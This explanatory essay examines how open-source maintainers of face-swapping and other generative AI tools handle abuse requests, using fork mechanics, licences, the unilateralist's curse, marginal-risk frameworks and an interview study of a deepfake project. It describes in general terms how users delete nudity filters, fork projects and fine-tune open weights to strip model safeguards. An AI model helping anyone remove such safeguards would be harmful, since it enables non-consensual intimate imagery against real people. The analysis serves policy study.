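# How open-source maintainers respond to abuse of generative AI tools

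## What a maintainer of an open AI tool can and cannot control

Open-source generative AI tools are programs that make or alter images, video, speech or computer code. Their developers publish them for anyone to copy, run and change. Some swap one person's face for another's in a video. Others clone a voice from a recording, draw pictures from a written description, or search computer systems for security holes. Film-makers, satirists, researchers and hobbyists use them, and so do people who want to harm someone. One such harm is non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

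Maintainers of open AI tools receive some awkward requests. Users may ask for a feature that would be useful to a harasser, or for the removal of a safety check, while a victim may ask for the whole tool to be taken offline. Maintainers have less power to respond than a company would, because nobody can take back a tool that someone has already downloaded.

### How an open-source project works

A project's code sits in a repository, an online folder that also keeps the history of every change. Most repositories are on a hosting platform, a service that stores and distributes other people's code or models. GitHub is used mainly for code, and Hugging Face and Civitai mainly for AI models. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, a handbook for newcomers, sorts the people around a project by role. The author created it, the owner has administrative control of the repository, maintainers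 steer and manage the project, contributors have added something to it, and community members use it. One person can hold several of these roles. The maintainer's role matters most in dealing with abuse, because a maintainer decides what goes into the project and who may take part in its official spaces, such as its issue page or chat server.

Outsiders reach a maintainer mainly through issues and pull requests. An issue is a public message on the project's page that reports a fault or asks for something. A pull request contains a proposed change, which the maintainer can merge into the official version or reject.

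AI tools need both code and weights, the numbers set during training that a model uses to compute its output. Anyone can run and modify open weights, which are weights that developers have published. People modify weights by training the model further, rather than by editing them line by line like code. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Beyond the binary* that others can use such training to get around a model's built-in safeguards.

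A fork is a copy of a project that others can change and publish without the original maintainer's consent. On GitHub, it starts as a duplicate of the original, or "upstream", repository but has its own members, issues and settings. According to GitHub's guide *Forks*, the owner of a public fork controls access to it. If a maintainer deletes a public repository, an active public fork becomes the new upstream repository. If the maintainer makes the repository private, its public forks stay public.

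Karl Fogel, in the chapter *Social and Political Infrastructure* of *Producing Open Source Software*, argues that open-source projects have no true dictators because anyone can fork them. A leader has to compromise with followers who can copy the whole project and continue it elsewhere. Fogel adds that real splits are very rare, since they usually hurt everyone involved. That reasoning fits quarrels between developers who all need a project that other people are working on. It applies less well to a would-be abuser who only wants to remove one safety check, because that person needs only a copy that runs.

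### Licences and Freedom 0

An open licence gives strangers legal permission to run, study, change and share a program. The best-known principle behind it is Freedom 0, which the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines as the freedom to run a program "as you wish, for any purpose". Three more freedoms cover studying and changing the program, passing on copies, and passing on changed versions. Under Freedom 0, only the user's purpose counts. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, takes the same position. Its list of common questions says a developer cannot stop "evil people" from using a program: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

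The argument for such a sweeping rule is practical as well as moral. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, the GNU Project imagines every developer writing personal objections into the licence, so that one program bans processing meat and another bans processing any vegetable except spinach. Because a computer system contains many programs by many people, its user would have to check many licences before each task and could not count on the system for anything. This objection is stronger against a hundred idiosyncratic bans than against a single ban that nearly everyone supports, such as one on sexual images of people who did not consent. Some developers have adopted licences with terms of that sort.

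A maintainer may build in a nudity filter and still call the program free software, because rejecting certain inputs does not violate Freedom 0 of the definition. But the other freedoms entitle users to remove the filter and publish the result. The definition also requires the permission to be irrevocable for anyone who has kept to its terms. A maintainer who regrets an open licence can sometimes release later versions under a stricter one, but copies already in circulation keep the old terms.

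### The face-swapping code of 2017

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit member who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. Samantha Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, reported that the user was a programmer, not employed as a researcher, who had built the software on freely available libraries, including Google's TensorFlow. When Cole asked about consent and blackmail, the programmer replied that any technology can be used with bad motives and that it is impossible to stop this.

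Cole's article appeared on 11 December 2017. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, records that another person put the code on GitHub four days later, in a repository called *deepfakes_faceswap* that was smaller than nine kilobytes. The page reproduced a message from the original programmer, who called the code "embarrassingly simple" and saw no point in keeping it secret. By January 2025 the repository had 1,006 forks. Most of these may not be rival projects, since developers also fork a repository to prepare a pull request, but each is a copy that someone else controls.

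The first copy soon looked neglected, and other users opened a second repository under the name "deepfakes". In a notice preserved in a surviving fork of *deepfakes_faceswap*, they told visitors that the original programmer did not run the repository and was welcome to take it over. Vice reported that by mid-January 2018 Reddit users had built the method into FakeApp, an application that people could use without programming. Within weeks, decisions about the software had passed to people its author had not chosen. Widder, Nafus and colleagues note in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022) that many open-source projects descend from the Reddit code, including the one whose contributors they interviewed.

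### Four kinds of request

Some users ask for a capability that has not been coded yet, such as face-swapping during a live video call. If the maintainer declines, those users have to write it themselves or find someone who can, and how long that delays them depends on how hard the work is. Many such requests are ambiguous, because a film student and a blackmailer both want higher resolution and fewer visible seams. Features like these are misuse-prone, meaning that their abuse is foreseeable and hard to separate from their legitimate use.

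Other people want a safeguard removed. In these cases, the tool can already do what the user wants but a check blocks it, so getting the result after a refusal usually takes little work.

A user might ask for help with an abusive use that requires no change to the software, such as by asking why a particular classmate's face comes out blurred. The maintainer can decline to give time or knowledge to the request. Forking the software does not provide either, though other users may supply both.

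Requests to take a tool down usually come from journalists, a hosting platform, the authorities or people who found themselves in the images. In this case, restraint by the maintainer means agreeing to the request, often after copies have already spread.

### From issue page to fork

Suppose a face-swapping tool checks each picture for nudity and stops when it finds any. Real tools have such filters, though this case is hypothetical. A user opens an issue asking for the filter to be removed because it also blocks beach photographs. The maintainer decides whether to remove it. The standard advice, given in Open Source Guides' *What does it mean to be a maintainer?*, is to thank the person, explain why the idea does not fit, and close the request. The guide also quotes a saying among developers, "No is temporary, yes is forever", which means that a maintainer can always add a feature later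 but will find it hard to remove one. In this case, the maintainer points to the project's rules and closes the issue.

The user returns with a pull request that deletes the filter. The maintainer decides what to merge and declines it, so the official version keeps the filter. The user then posts a string of angry comments, one of which shows that the pictures are of a former girlfriend. The maintainer blocks the account. According to GitHub's *Blocking a user from your personal account*, a blocked person can no longer open issues, send pull requests or comment in the maintainer's repositories, or fork them.

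The block applies only to one account on one platform, and the user downloaded the code weeks ago. On a private computer, the user alone decides what the program does, and the GNU Project's definition of free software explicitly includes the freedom to make private changes without telling anyone. If the user keeps the changes private, neither the maintainer nor GitHub will learn of them.

Suppose instead that the user publishes the altered copy as a fork from a second account. The user is now the fork's maintainer and merges the deletion without needing anyone's approval, including the original maintainer's. Both handbooks from Open Source Guides recommend forking to people who disagree with a project's direction. This is sensible advice for disagreements about design, but people with worse reasons can fork a project in the same way.

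The hosting platform can still intervene. Since 2024, GitHub has barred projects made specifically for non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation. In the discussion of that rule, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, the maintainer of one face-swapping program reported being ordered to remove links to a deepfake forum or lose the repository. GitHub's staff consider how a project describes its purpose, so a fork with a bland description may well stay up. If GitHub removes it, the user who made it can look for another host. Other users decide whether to switch to the fork, which has no filter but also no experienced developer to fix it when a new graphics card or library breaks it.

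### Means of restraint

A maintainer who wants to limit abuse can combine several measures:

- Refuse the feature, which means declining to write a misuse-prone function or to merge one that somebody else has written.
- Add a removable filter, a safeguard around the model in code that a user can edit.
- Withhold a capability, for example by keeping back one component or by leaving certain material out of the training data.
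- Choose a behavioural-use licence, which permits copying and modification but forbids listed harmful uses, and which therefore falls outside the definitions of free and open-source software.
- Deny support, by leaving questions about abusive uses unanswered and banning the people who ask them.
- Withdraw the project, by deleting or closing a repository that was already public.

Forking affects each measure differently. Forkers can delete a filter that ships with the code. They can't copy a component the maintainer never published, though someone may build a substitute. The licence still legally binds the forker, but this helps only if the forker cares about the law or someone enforces it. Withdrawing the tool ends official downloads and updates but doesn't affect existing copies.

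### A company with its own servers

When a company keeps its model private, users can reach it only through the company's website or programming interface. The company can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who uses it for what, as the Combating Terrorism Center explains in *Guardrails Under Test*. A user who asked such a company to remove the nudity filter would have no code to edit or fork. If that user kept trying, the company could close the account, and if someone found a way past the filter, the company could fix it for everyone at once.

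Closed developers have more control over misuse than open-source maintainers, but the difference is one of degree. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted in its November update that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past AI models' safeguards about half the time. However, a closed developer that fails to stop a user can still notice the attempt and act on it later. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the policy institute IISD, the 2026 edition found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. Open models can still have some oversight, because many people run them on rented servers. The firm that owns the servers can refuse a customer much as a closed developer can, but it cannot stop that customer from running the same model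 at home.

### Prevention, delay, cost or displacement

Decentralised restraint consists of limits that many independent developers adopt voluntarily, with no authority over them all. Whether it works as a safety mechanism depends on what happens after a developer refuses. The refusal may prevent some people from ever making abusive images. It may only delay the abuse until another developer supplies the missing piece. It may add friction, so that abuse takes more time, skill or risk but remains possible. Or it may cause displacement, in which users and files move elsewhere and the abuse continues.

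David Gray Widder, who led the interview study, takes a position at the modest end of this range. In an essay for Stack Overflow, *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*, Widder draws on computer security, where no measure stops every attack, and suggests that developers aim to make harmful uses "less likely, less convenient, or more costly". This aim is reasonable but hard to check, because a project's issue page doesn't show whether a refusal deterred people or just sent them elsewhere.

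Reddit's deepfake ban shows how hard it is to measure the effect of a restriction. Reddit removed its deepfake forum in February 2018, and a privately owned replacement, MrDeepFakes, went online eight days later, according to *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* by Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues. This was rapid displacement, but the opening date doesn't tell us how many of the forum's members followed, how many gave up, or how many newcomers never found the new site. Answering those questions requires counts from before and after a restriction, both in the place that imposed it and in the places where people could go next.

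## What theory predicts when any one developer can build the feature

A developer who refuses to build a feature can't stop others from building it. If fifty people can write the same feature and forty-nine decline, the last one can still publish it, and everyone else can copy the result. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations like this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, where each member of a group can act alone and the act affects others. They concluded that such a group will act too often even if every member means well.

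### The unilateralist's curse

The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders guess what an item is worth, and the highest guess wins. Even if the guesses are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Similarly, when any one developer can publish a feature, the person who most overrates its benefits decides for everyone whether it is released.

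In the mathematical version, each person's estimate of an initiative equals its unknown true value plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. Suppose a new face-swapping feature would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer will mistake the feature for a good one about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake rises to about 50% with four developers and 58% with five. It rises because each added developer could also make the mistake, even if they are no more reckless than the first. Good features don't face the same problem, because if one developer is too cautious, another will probably go ahead.

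Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, that errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, and that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. None of these assumptions fits open-source tools well. Some developers want money or the abusive images themselves, which makes publication more likely than the model implies. The same code does more damage in a popular project with a tutorial than in an obscure fork, so a popular project can reduce harm by refusing the feature even if it exists elsewhere.

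*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, includes an exception. If people's errors in judging an initiative have an upper limit, and the initiative's net harm exceeds that limit, no well-meaning person will undertake it, however large the group. A button that undresses people in photographs may come close to this case, and whoever builds one probably isn't making an honest mistake. The curse applies better to ambiguous requests, such as one for sharper output, where decent developers can disagree.

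### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations should become less willing to act alone, by enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. They describe three ways to do this.

Developers who could each build the feature can share their information and reasoning before any of them acts. This is difficult if they do not know who the others are, and discussing a dangerous idea can spread it. For example, a maintainer who asks on a public issue page whether anyone else would build a feature also draws attention to it.

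Members can also correct their own estimates without talking to each other. Each one supposes that everyone else has judged the initiative less favourably and asks what it would then be worth. Under the paper's assumptions, a member of a group of four should act only on an estimate above 1, rather than above zero. In the face-swapping example, this would cut the chance that the harmful feature appears from about 50% to 9%. It would also cut the chance that a mildly good feature, with a true value of 0.5, appears from 99% to 77%.

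The third remedy is to defer to a rule or a group, whatever one privately believes. This could mean following an existing law or custom, holding a majority vote, or having each person imagine how such a vote would go. As a precedent, Bostrom and colleagues cite the American microbiologists who in 1974 paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the next year. Developers of open tools would find this hard to copy, because nobody has a list of them and newcomers can join at any time. An imagined vote is more practical, but the result depends on who is included. A vote among people able to write face-swapping code would leave out the people whose faces might end up in the images. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that everyone affected might deserve a vote.

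They also concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. A critic's essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes up this concession. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but points out that institutions often catch individual mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite hints of side effects, because later trials will test for them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Open-source AI tools are closer to these exceptions than to the drug, because strangers can run the code as soon as it is public, with no trial beforehand to catch problems.

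### The chance that someone builds it

Let *p* be the chance that each developer builds the feature, which is lower when developers are more reluctant, and let *N* be the number who could build it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them decline is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that the feature exists is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each of 50 developers has an independent 5% chance of building the feature, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 92%. Halving every developer's chance lowers the total only to 72%. Lowering it to 10% would require cutting each developer's chance to about 0.2%. If just one developer refuses outright, the total falls by less than half a percentage point. The calculation doesn't depend on motives, so it applies to abusers as well as people who misjudge the benefits.

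The formula assumes that developers decide once, but in practice they can reconsider every year. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) instead models the wait until someone develops a capability. Each independent route to the capability has a constant rate of success, and the expected wait is one divided by the sum of those rates. If 50 developers each build the feature at a rate of 0.05 a year, the combined rate is 2.5 a year and the expected wait is 0.4 years, or about five months. Halving every developer's rate doubles the wait to 0.8 years, while one developer's refusal adds only about three days.

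| Developers able to build the feature | Chance or yearly rate for each | Chance that it exists | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 92% | 0.4 years |
| 50 | 0.025 | 72% | 0.8 years |
| 5 | 0.05 | 23% | 4 years |
| 5 | 0.025 | 12% | 8 years |

Developers' reluctance also has less effect over time on whether the feature exists. After three years, at least one of the 50 developers has almost certainly built it at the original rate, and the chance is still 98% at half that rate.

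The value of a delay depends on who has to wait. Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who can look for a substitute, from opportunists, who mostly use what is easy to get. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year even if the tool isn't published. Publishing it now therefore gives that adversary an expected gain, a year later, of only 39% of the tool's usefulness. An opportunist with no other way to get such a tool gains nearly all of its usefulness.

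For hacking tools, delay can give defenders time to repair their systems, but only if they work faster than attackers find substitutes. In one of Commey's examples, defenders finish repairs at a rate of 0.5 a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, so a one-year head start gives the defenders only an 11% chance of finishing first. For intimate imagery, a delay has some value even if nobody uses it to prepare, because it spares people whose images someone would otherwise have made during that time.

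### Shared norms and unequal skill

Developers do not decide independently, because they read the same forums, copy each other's rules and notice what well-known projects refuse. Suppose their community is equally likely to tolerate or condemn a feature, and each developer has a 9.5% chance of building it if the community tolerates it and a 0.5% chance if the community condemns it. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one developer builds the feature falls from 92%, if they decided independently, to 61%. The feature is nearly certain to appear if the community tolerates it, and has a 22% chance of appearing if the community condemns it.

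A refusal that changes other people's minds can therefore achieve far more than the three days in the calculation above. Conversely, a respected project that adds a doubtful feature makes it look normal. Neither effect is likely to influence someone who already wants to harm a particular person and has the skill to write the code.

The effect of refusals also depends on how skill is distributed. Suppose five experts account for nine-tenths of the combined rate of 2.5 a year, and 45 less experienced developers account for the rest. If the five experts refuse, the expected wait rises from 0.4 years to 4. If all 50 were equally capable, five refusals would add only about 16 days. Restraint by a few specialists can therefore greatly delay difficult work, such as making a face swap run smoothly on live video. It has much less effect on simple work that beginners can do, such as deleting a nudity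 filter. Even the long delay is fragile, because if one of the five experts changes their mind, the wait drops from 4 years to about 1.4.

### Scarce components

Some features need something few people can supply, such as a pretrained model, which has already gone through long and expensive initial training. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues estimated in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that training Meta's Llama 2 language models would cost around $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that fine-tuning a model, or training it further on a smaller set of data, typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. They estimate that thousands of developers modify other people's models, and they expect that governments will need rules for the original developers.

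If a feature needs a component that isn't available yet, the wait is longer because programmers can't finish the feature without it. Suppose the component is expected to take three years to arrive and the remaining work another 0.4 years. If programmers become half as willing to do that work, it takes twice as long, and the total wait rises from 3.4 years to 3.8. If instead the component takes twice as long to arrive, the total wait rises to 6.4 years.

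A component stops being scarce once its supplier publishes it. The *International AI Safety Report* noted in January 2025 that even Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable open models, fits on a USB stick. A competitor can also end the scarcity by publishing something similar. According to the report's November 2025 update, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and a 2026 essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, puts the gap at about six months. A company that withholds a general-purpose model may therefore delay open access to similar capabilities by only months. The essay suggests that closed AI systems, if aligned with human interests, could use those months to warn people about dangerous open models and prepare for them.

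Computing power and hosting are different because their suppliers provide them continuously and can stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that cloud providers, model developers and hosting platforms can each manage risks in different ways. A hosting platform, for instance, can make a tool harder to find even if the tool runs on a home computer. According to the January 2025 report, removing a model from the main platforms stops many casual abusers, although a determined one can still find a copy.

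Giving a few suppliers this power can produce the opposite mistake. If a project needs several parties' consent, the most pessimistic one decides, and Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Suppose a harmless tool needs a model developer, a cloud provider and a hosting platform, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing it. The chance that at least one blocks it is 27%.

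### Marginal risk

The calculations so far treat a feature as either existing or not, but most new features resemble something people can already use. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that an open model adds beyond closed models and older technology. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
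2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to fake intimate images. People had long made them with Photoshop and face-swapping software, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models also let people tailor a model to one person, and non-experts could easily use the tailored version once someone shared it. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable. They thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying models, many of which run on a phone or laptop, but feasible to crack down on the distribution of models tailored for abuse. Later evidence supports their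 concern about the added risk. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cites several studies that attribute a significant increase in intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the open release of image generators.

In February 2024 they reached a different verdict on software that searches for security holes. They rated its marginal risk low because attackers already had automated tools and nobody was known to have used an open model successfully for this purpose. *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that AI systems have since proved able to hack effectively, so that verdict is now out of date for hacking tools. A maintainer would have to repeat the assessment as models improve.

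The framework requires more than the common excuse that a feature would exist anyway. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined had not completed all of its steps. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends comparing new models with existing tools, but reports that most evaluations do not do so systematically.

A serious objection is that everyone can call their own contribution negligible. In the example of 50 developers, each adds only 0.4 percentage points to the chance that the feature exists, given what the other 49 may do. Those contributions add up to about 20 points, although the total chance is 92%. The remaining 72 points come from cases where at least two developers would have built the feature, so the absence of any one of them would have changed nothing. A forum essay titled *marginal risk is bs* adds that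 developers can make an increase in risk look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps.

The same reasoning has entered company policy. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six AI companies' safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. This could allow a company to weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues warn that one company lowering its standards could lead many others to do the same at once, or that small increases in risk could accumulate unnoticed. They add that matching a competitor leaves the total risk unchanged only if harm does not grow with the number of users. Intimate imagery does not meet that condition, because each new abuser can create new victims.

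The prediction depends partly on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between comparing a release with the world before modern AI and comparing it with a world that includes the riskiest models already available. With the second baseline, every release can look safe while the total danger keeps growing. A maintainer will find that a face-swapping feature adds a lot of risk compared with the photo editors of 2015, but may find that it adds none compared with last month's fork. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* recommends setting a tolerable level of total risk first. A company or regulator might do that, but independent maintainers have nobody to set the level for them. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not a complete method for deciding on releases and does not make developers coordinate.

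### Four testable predictions

The theory leads to four predictions about real projects:

- **Refusal rarely prevents a feature from existing.** If many people can write it, an equivalent should appear in a fork or a rival project. The prediction would be in trouble if easy, popular features often stayed missing for years after a refusal.
- **Refusal can delay a feature.** The delay should be longest for work that few developers can do, and close to zero for deleting a filter.
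- **Restrictions can deter unskilled users even when a substitute exists.** Commey's model allows for this, because opportunists may not bother to remove a safeguard that an expert could strip out. The size of the effect is an assumption in the model, so only observation can supply it. Total abuse should fall, including abuse in the places where users go next.
- **Restraint works best where a component is scarce.** A developer who withholds a costly model should delay abuse more than one who declines to write a simple interface. The advantage should shrink once someone else publishes a comparable model.

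## What maintainers say in interviews and forum records

All four predictions concern what happens after a developer refuses, but whether developers refuse at all depends partly on what they think refusing can achieve. The fullest evidence on this comes from Widder and colleagues, who interviewed eleven members of one unnamed open-source face-swapping project and observed its chat server and GitHub page. The project's members believed they had very little control over what people did with the software, and its leaders decided against building limits into it. But the leaders did ban people who asked for help making pornography.

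### One project, eleven interviews

The researchers chose this project because it had taken a public stand on ethics. Its first leader had copied the 2017 face-swapping code from Reddit to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote the code and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), under which anyone who publishes a modified version must give its users the same freedoms. More than 500 people were often online at once in the project's official spaces, where they asked for technical help and shared their videos. The leaders were unelected, and they usually invited people who had contributed code or made impressive deepfakes to join them.

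The interviewees included developers, testers, moderators, volunteers who answered questions, and people who used the program for fun or for work. They had a median of seven years of programming experience and two years of experience working with AI. Most interviews lasted about an hour.

The sample is small and probably favourable. A leader helped write the invitation and posted it on the chat server, so people the moderators had banned, or who had downloaded the program but never joined the server, were unlikely to see it. All eleven interviewees identified as male, while a 2019 study cited in the paper found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, almost all of it showing women. Widder and colleagues warn that what people say in interviews may not match what they do, and that open-source communities vary too much for one to represent the rest. They presented the work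 in June 2022, so the interviews also predate the current generation of image and video tools.

### The licence and Freedom 0

Leaders told the researchers that they couldn't restrict the project's users because it was open source. "There are no restrictions on it," one said. "And we can't do anything about that." They also thought it was too late to change the licence. One interviewee said the GPL had "no takesies-backsies", and a contributor expected a closed version to require rewriting everything from scratch. A moderator thought that giving up the open licence would "kill the project", because fewer people would offer free help and ideas.

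Widder and colleagues point out that the leader who complained of having no control had helped to choose the licence. They accept that changing it had since become practically impossible, because that would need the consent of many anonymous past contributors. But the leaders could still add a filter to the official version, because an open licence doesn't rule one out.

The software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke replied to the members' reasons in a talk, *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*, sorting them into arguments from Freedom 0, openness, neutrality and inevitability. Ehmke wrote the Contributor Covenant, a popular code of conduct for open-source projects, and the Hippocratic License, which makes the use of software conditional on respect for human rights. Discussing the talk on the podcast Dead Code, Ehmke objected that Freedom 0 protects other software developers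 and ignores "collateral users", people who have software used on them without their consent, such as those whose faces end up in the videos. Ehmke added that the developers gave up their power to restrict the software when they adopted an open licence, and then treated their lack of power as a fact about the world.

According to Hackcurio's *Free and Open Source*, Richard Stallman, who wrote the free software definition, and other defenders of Freedom 0 refused even small exceptions because they feared that a few restrictions would lead to many more. That fear makes most sense for licence terms, which apply to every later program that uses the code. A filter in one program creates no such obligation for anyone else. The wider dispute is unresolved. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where people from several sectors who wanted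 AI to be both open and responsible disagreed about whether openness should be mandatory or conditional.

Members also argued that open code protects users. One described a closed face-swapping app, built on the original Reddit algorithm, whose developer had hidden a program in it that used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. When code is published, anyone can check it for hidden programs like this. Widder and colleagues call such a program an implementation harm, which developers can fix by changing the software. A use-based harm occurs when someone hurts another person with software that works as its developers intended. Publishing the code helps outsiders find implementation harms, but it doesn't reveal who is using the program or for what, and it means abusers don't have to write their own.

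### Filters and hostile forks

The leaders had discussed a filter that would recognise pornographic images and stop the program from processing them. They had also considered visible or hidden watermarks to mark each video as fake. Many members saw "no point" in such measures because someone could "just rip it out again". Others objected on moral grounds, saying that forcing a restriction on people would "actively invade our user systems".

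One participant disagreed, saying that people who wanted to make problematic pornography usually had little interest in how the software worked and only wanted the result. The participant thought a restriction could therefore "stop a lot of people already", though very good programmers would remove it. Widder defends the same view on an Open Source Initiative podcast, *Episode 4*, and calls such a restriction a "speed bump". Widder argues that stopping even 10% of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women it spared.

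The 10% figure is an illustration. The leaders decided against a filter, so neither side had results from trying one in the project. The optimistic participant's reasoning also depended on how hard the edit was for someone who couldn't program. AI coding assistants can now make small changes like this for them, so the edit is probably less of an obstacle than it was.

One leader thought that adding a filter would be "shooting yourself in the foot", because someone would fork the project and everyone would move to the unfiltered version, which would have neither the project's ethical guidelines nor its moderators. Another participant also expected deletion to backfire, recalling that when GitHub removed a project that music pirates used, copies of its code spread widely. Widder and colleagues connect this with the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention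 to it.

The argument about forks is plausible for some users. Someone unsure what is acceptable may learn it from moderators, and someone irritated that the filter blocks innocent beach scenes may leave. But moderators already had little influence over committed abusers. As another leader said of people making pornography, "they're not going to tell us". People who already hide their purpose escape very little supervision by moving to a fork.

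People who wanted help with pornography could also already get it elsewhere. Vice reported that DeepFaceLab, another popular open-source face-swapping program, directed users who wanted to learn the software to MrDeepFakes, the pornography site that had replaced Reddit's forum. That a permissive rival already existed weakens the fear that a filter would create one, but it also means the project's users could easily have left.

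### Inevitability

"This genie's out of the bottle," one participant said, and many others agreed. They argued that if their project deleted everything that day, other programs would do the same job. One leader believed that somebody had probably used the software to try to influence an election, but said they would otherwise have found another app. The leader also thought that face-swapping would have arrived whether or not any one developer was involved. Several participants also expected little from the law, predicting that a ban would push the technology underground while other countries continued to develop it.

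The inevitability argument is partly right, since one refusal among many rarely decides whether a feature exists, as the earlier calculations show. The members went further and concluded that their own work made no difference. Widder answers in the Open Source Initiative podcast that face-swapping might not improve as fast without them, because open-source projects are usually short of labour and developers can spend their time on something else. The moderator who feared losing free help evidently thought labour was scarce too. If contributors were as easy to replace as the argument implies, losing some of them wouldn't kill a project.

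The field of amateur deepfake tools also appears to have been small. The company Deeptrace searched the open web and found that the code behind most of the world's amateur deepfakes was in eight GitHub repositories, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. A handful of maintainers could therefore affect how quickly the tools improved. Some researchers, including Siwei Lyu's group at the State University of New York at Buffalo, never published their code. Lyu, who studied digital forensics, told the magazine, "It's too dangerous."

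On Dead Code, Ehmke attacks the moral side of the argument with a parable. A stranger asks a locksmith to open a safe. The locksmith suspects something is wrong but reasons that the stranger would only go to the next locksmith. Ehmke says that anyone who accepts this reasoning need only behave as well as the least ethical person they can imagine. The parable's point about blame holds even if the next locksmith opens the safe an hour later. Widder's reply is about consequences, so it would fail if thousands of equally good developers were ready to take over.

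Ehmke advises developers to write a "negative road map", a list of things they will refuse to build, before anyone asks for them. For a maintainer, this would mean deciding how to handle misuse-prone features before many users are waiting for an answer.

### Neutral tools

Some members placed all the responsibility on users. One compared the project to the people who make paint and canvas, whom nobody blames for an offensive picture. Others compared it to Photoshop. One pointed to the medical use of cannabis and psychedelic drugs and argued against holding back a wonderful technology because a few people would misuse it. In its public statement, the project said that people could use its technology, like any other, for good or ill.

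Widder answers that a person can throw a gun like a frisbee or kill someone with a frisbee, but each object makes one of these uses much easier than the other. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), Ehmke discussed the philosopher Noam Chomsky's remark that technology is neutral like a hammer, which a builder or a torturer can use. Ehmke said that Chomsky had in mind broad technologies such as the internet, and that software developers now use the comparison as a "moral firewall" around much more specific products.

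The Photoshop comparison is stronger than Ehmke allows, because face-swapping programs have legitimate uses in film, art and satire. But these programs automate much of the work that takes practice in Photoshop, so the comparison is also about design. The members knew that design affected use. One minor contributor guessed that the leaders kept the program difficult on purpose to deter people with bad intentions and little technical knowledge, but a leader said the goal was to make machine learning "as accessible as possible".

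Several members also said that deepfakes were harmless because home-made ones rarely looked convincing, and one leader regarded poor quality as an implicit label. But the leaders were working to make the results more realistic, which would remove that safeguard if they succeeded.

Leaders also argued that if deepfakes became common, people would stop automatically trusting videos and would be harder to fool. Widder and colleagues call this argument inoculation. It may help against political deception, but it does much less for someone in a fake intimate video, because viewers can use the video to humiliate that person even when they know it is fake.

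### Refusing to help

The leaders had ruled out filters and a new licence, so they relied on their control over the project's official spaces and their own time. They posted a prominent statement that the software was for ethical uses and not for swapping faces without consent or hiding the fact that a video was fake. Even discussing sexual content on the chat server led to an immediate ban without further warning. Leaders also banned people who asked for help with forbidden deepfakes, often after discussing the case in private.

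The rule also covered consensual pornography. One leader had no objection to pornography itself but saw no practical way to check consent. The person in the video might be the user's wife or a neighbour's twelve-year-old daughter whom the user had secretly filmed, and the leader wasn't willing to spend time finding out. A blanket ban removed the need to check, but it also turned away some people who were doing nothing wrong.

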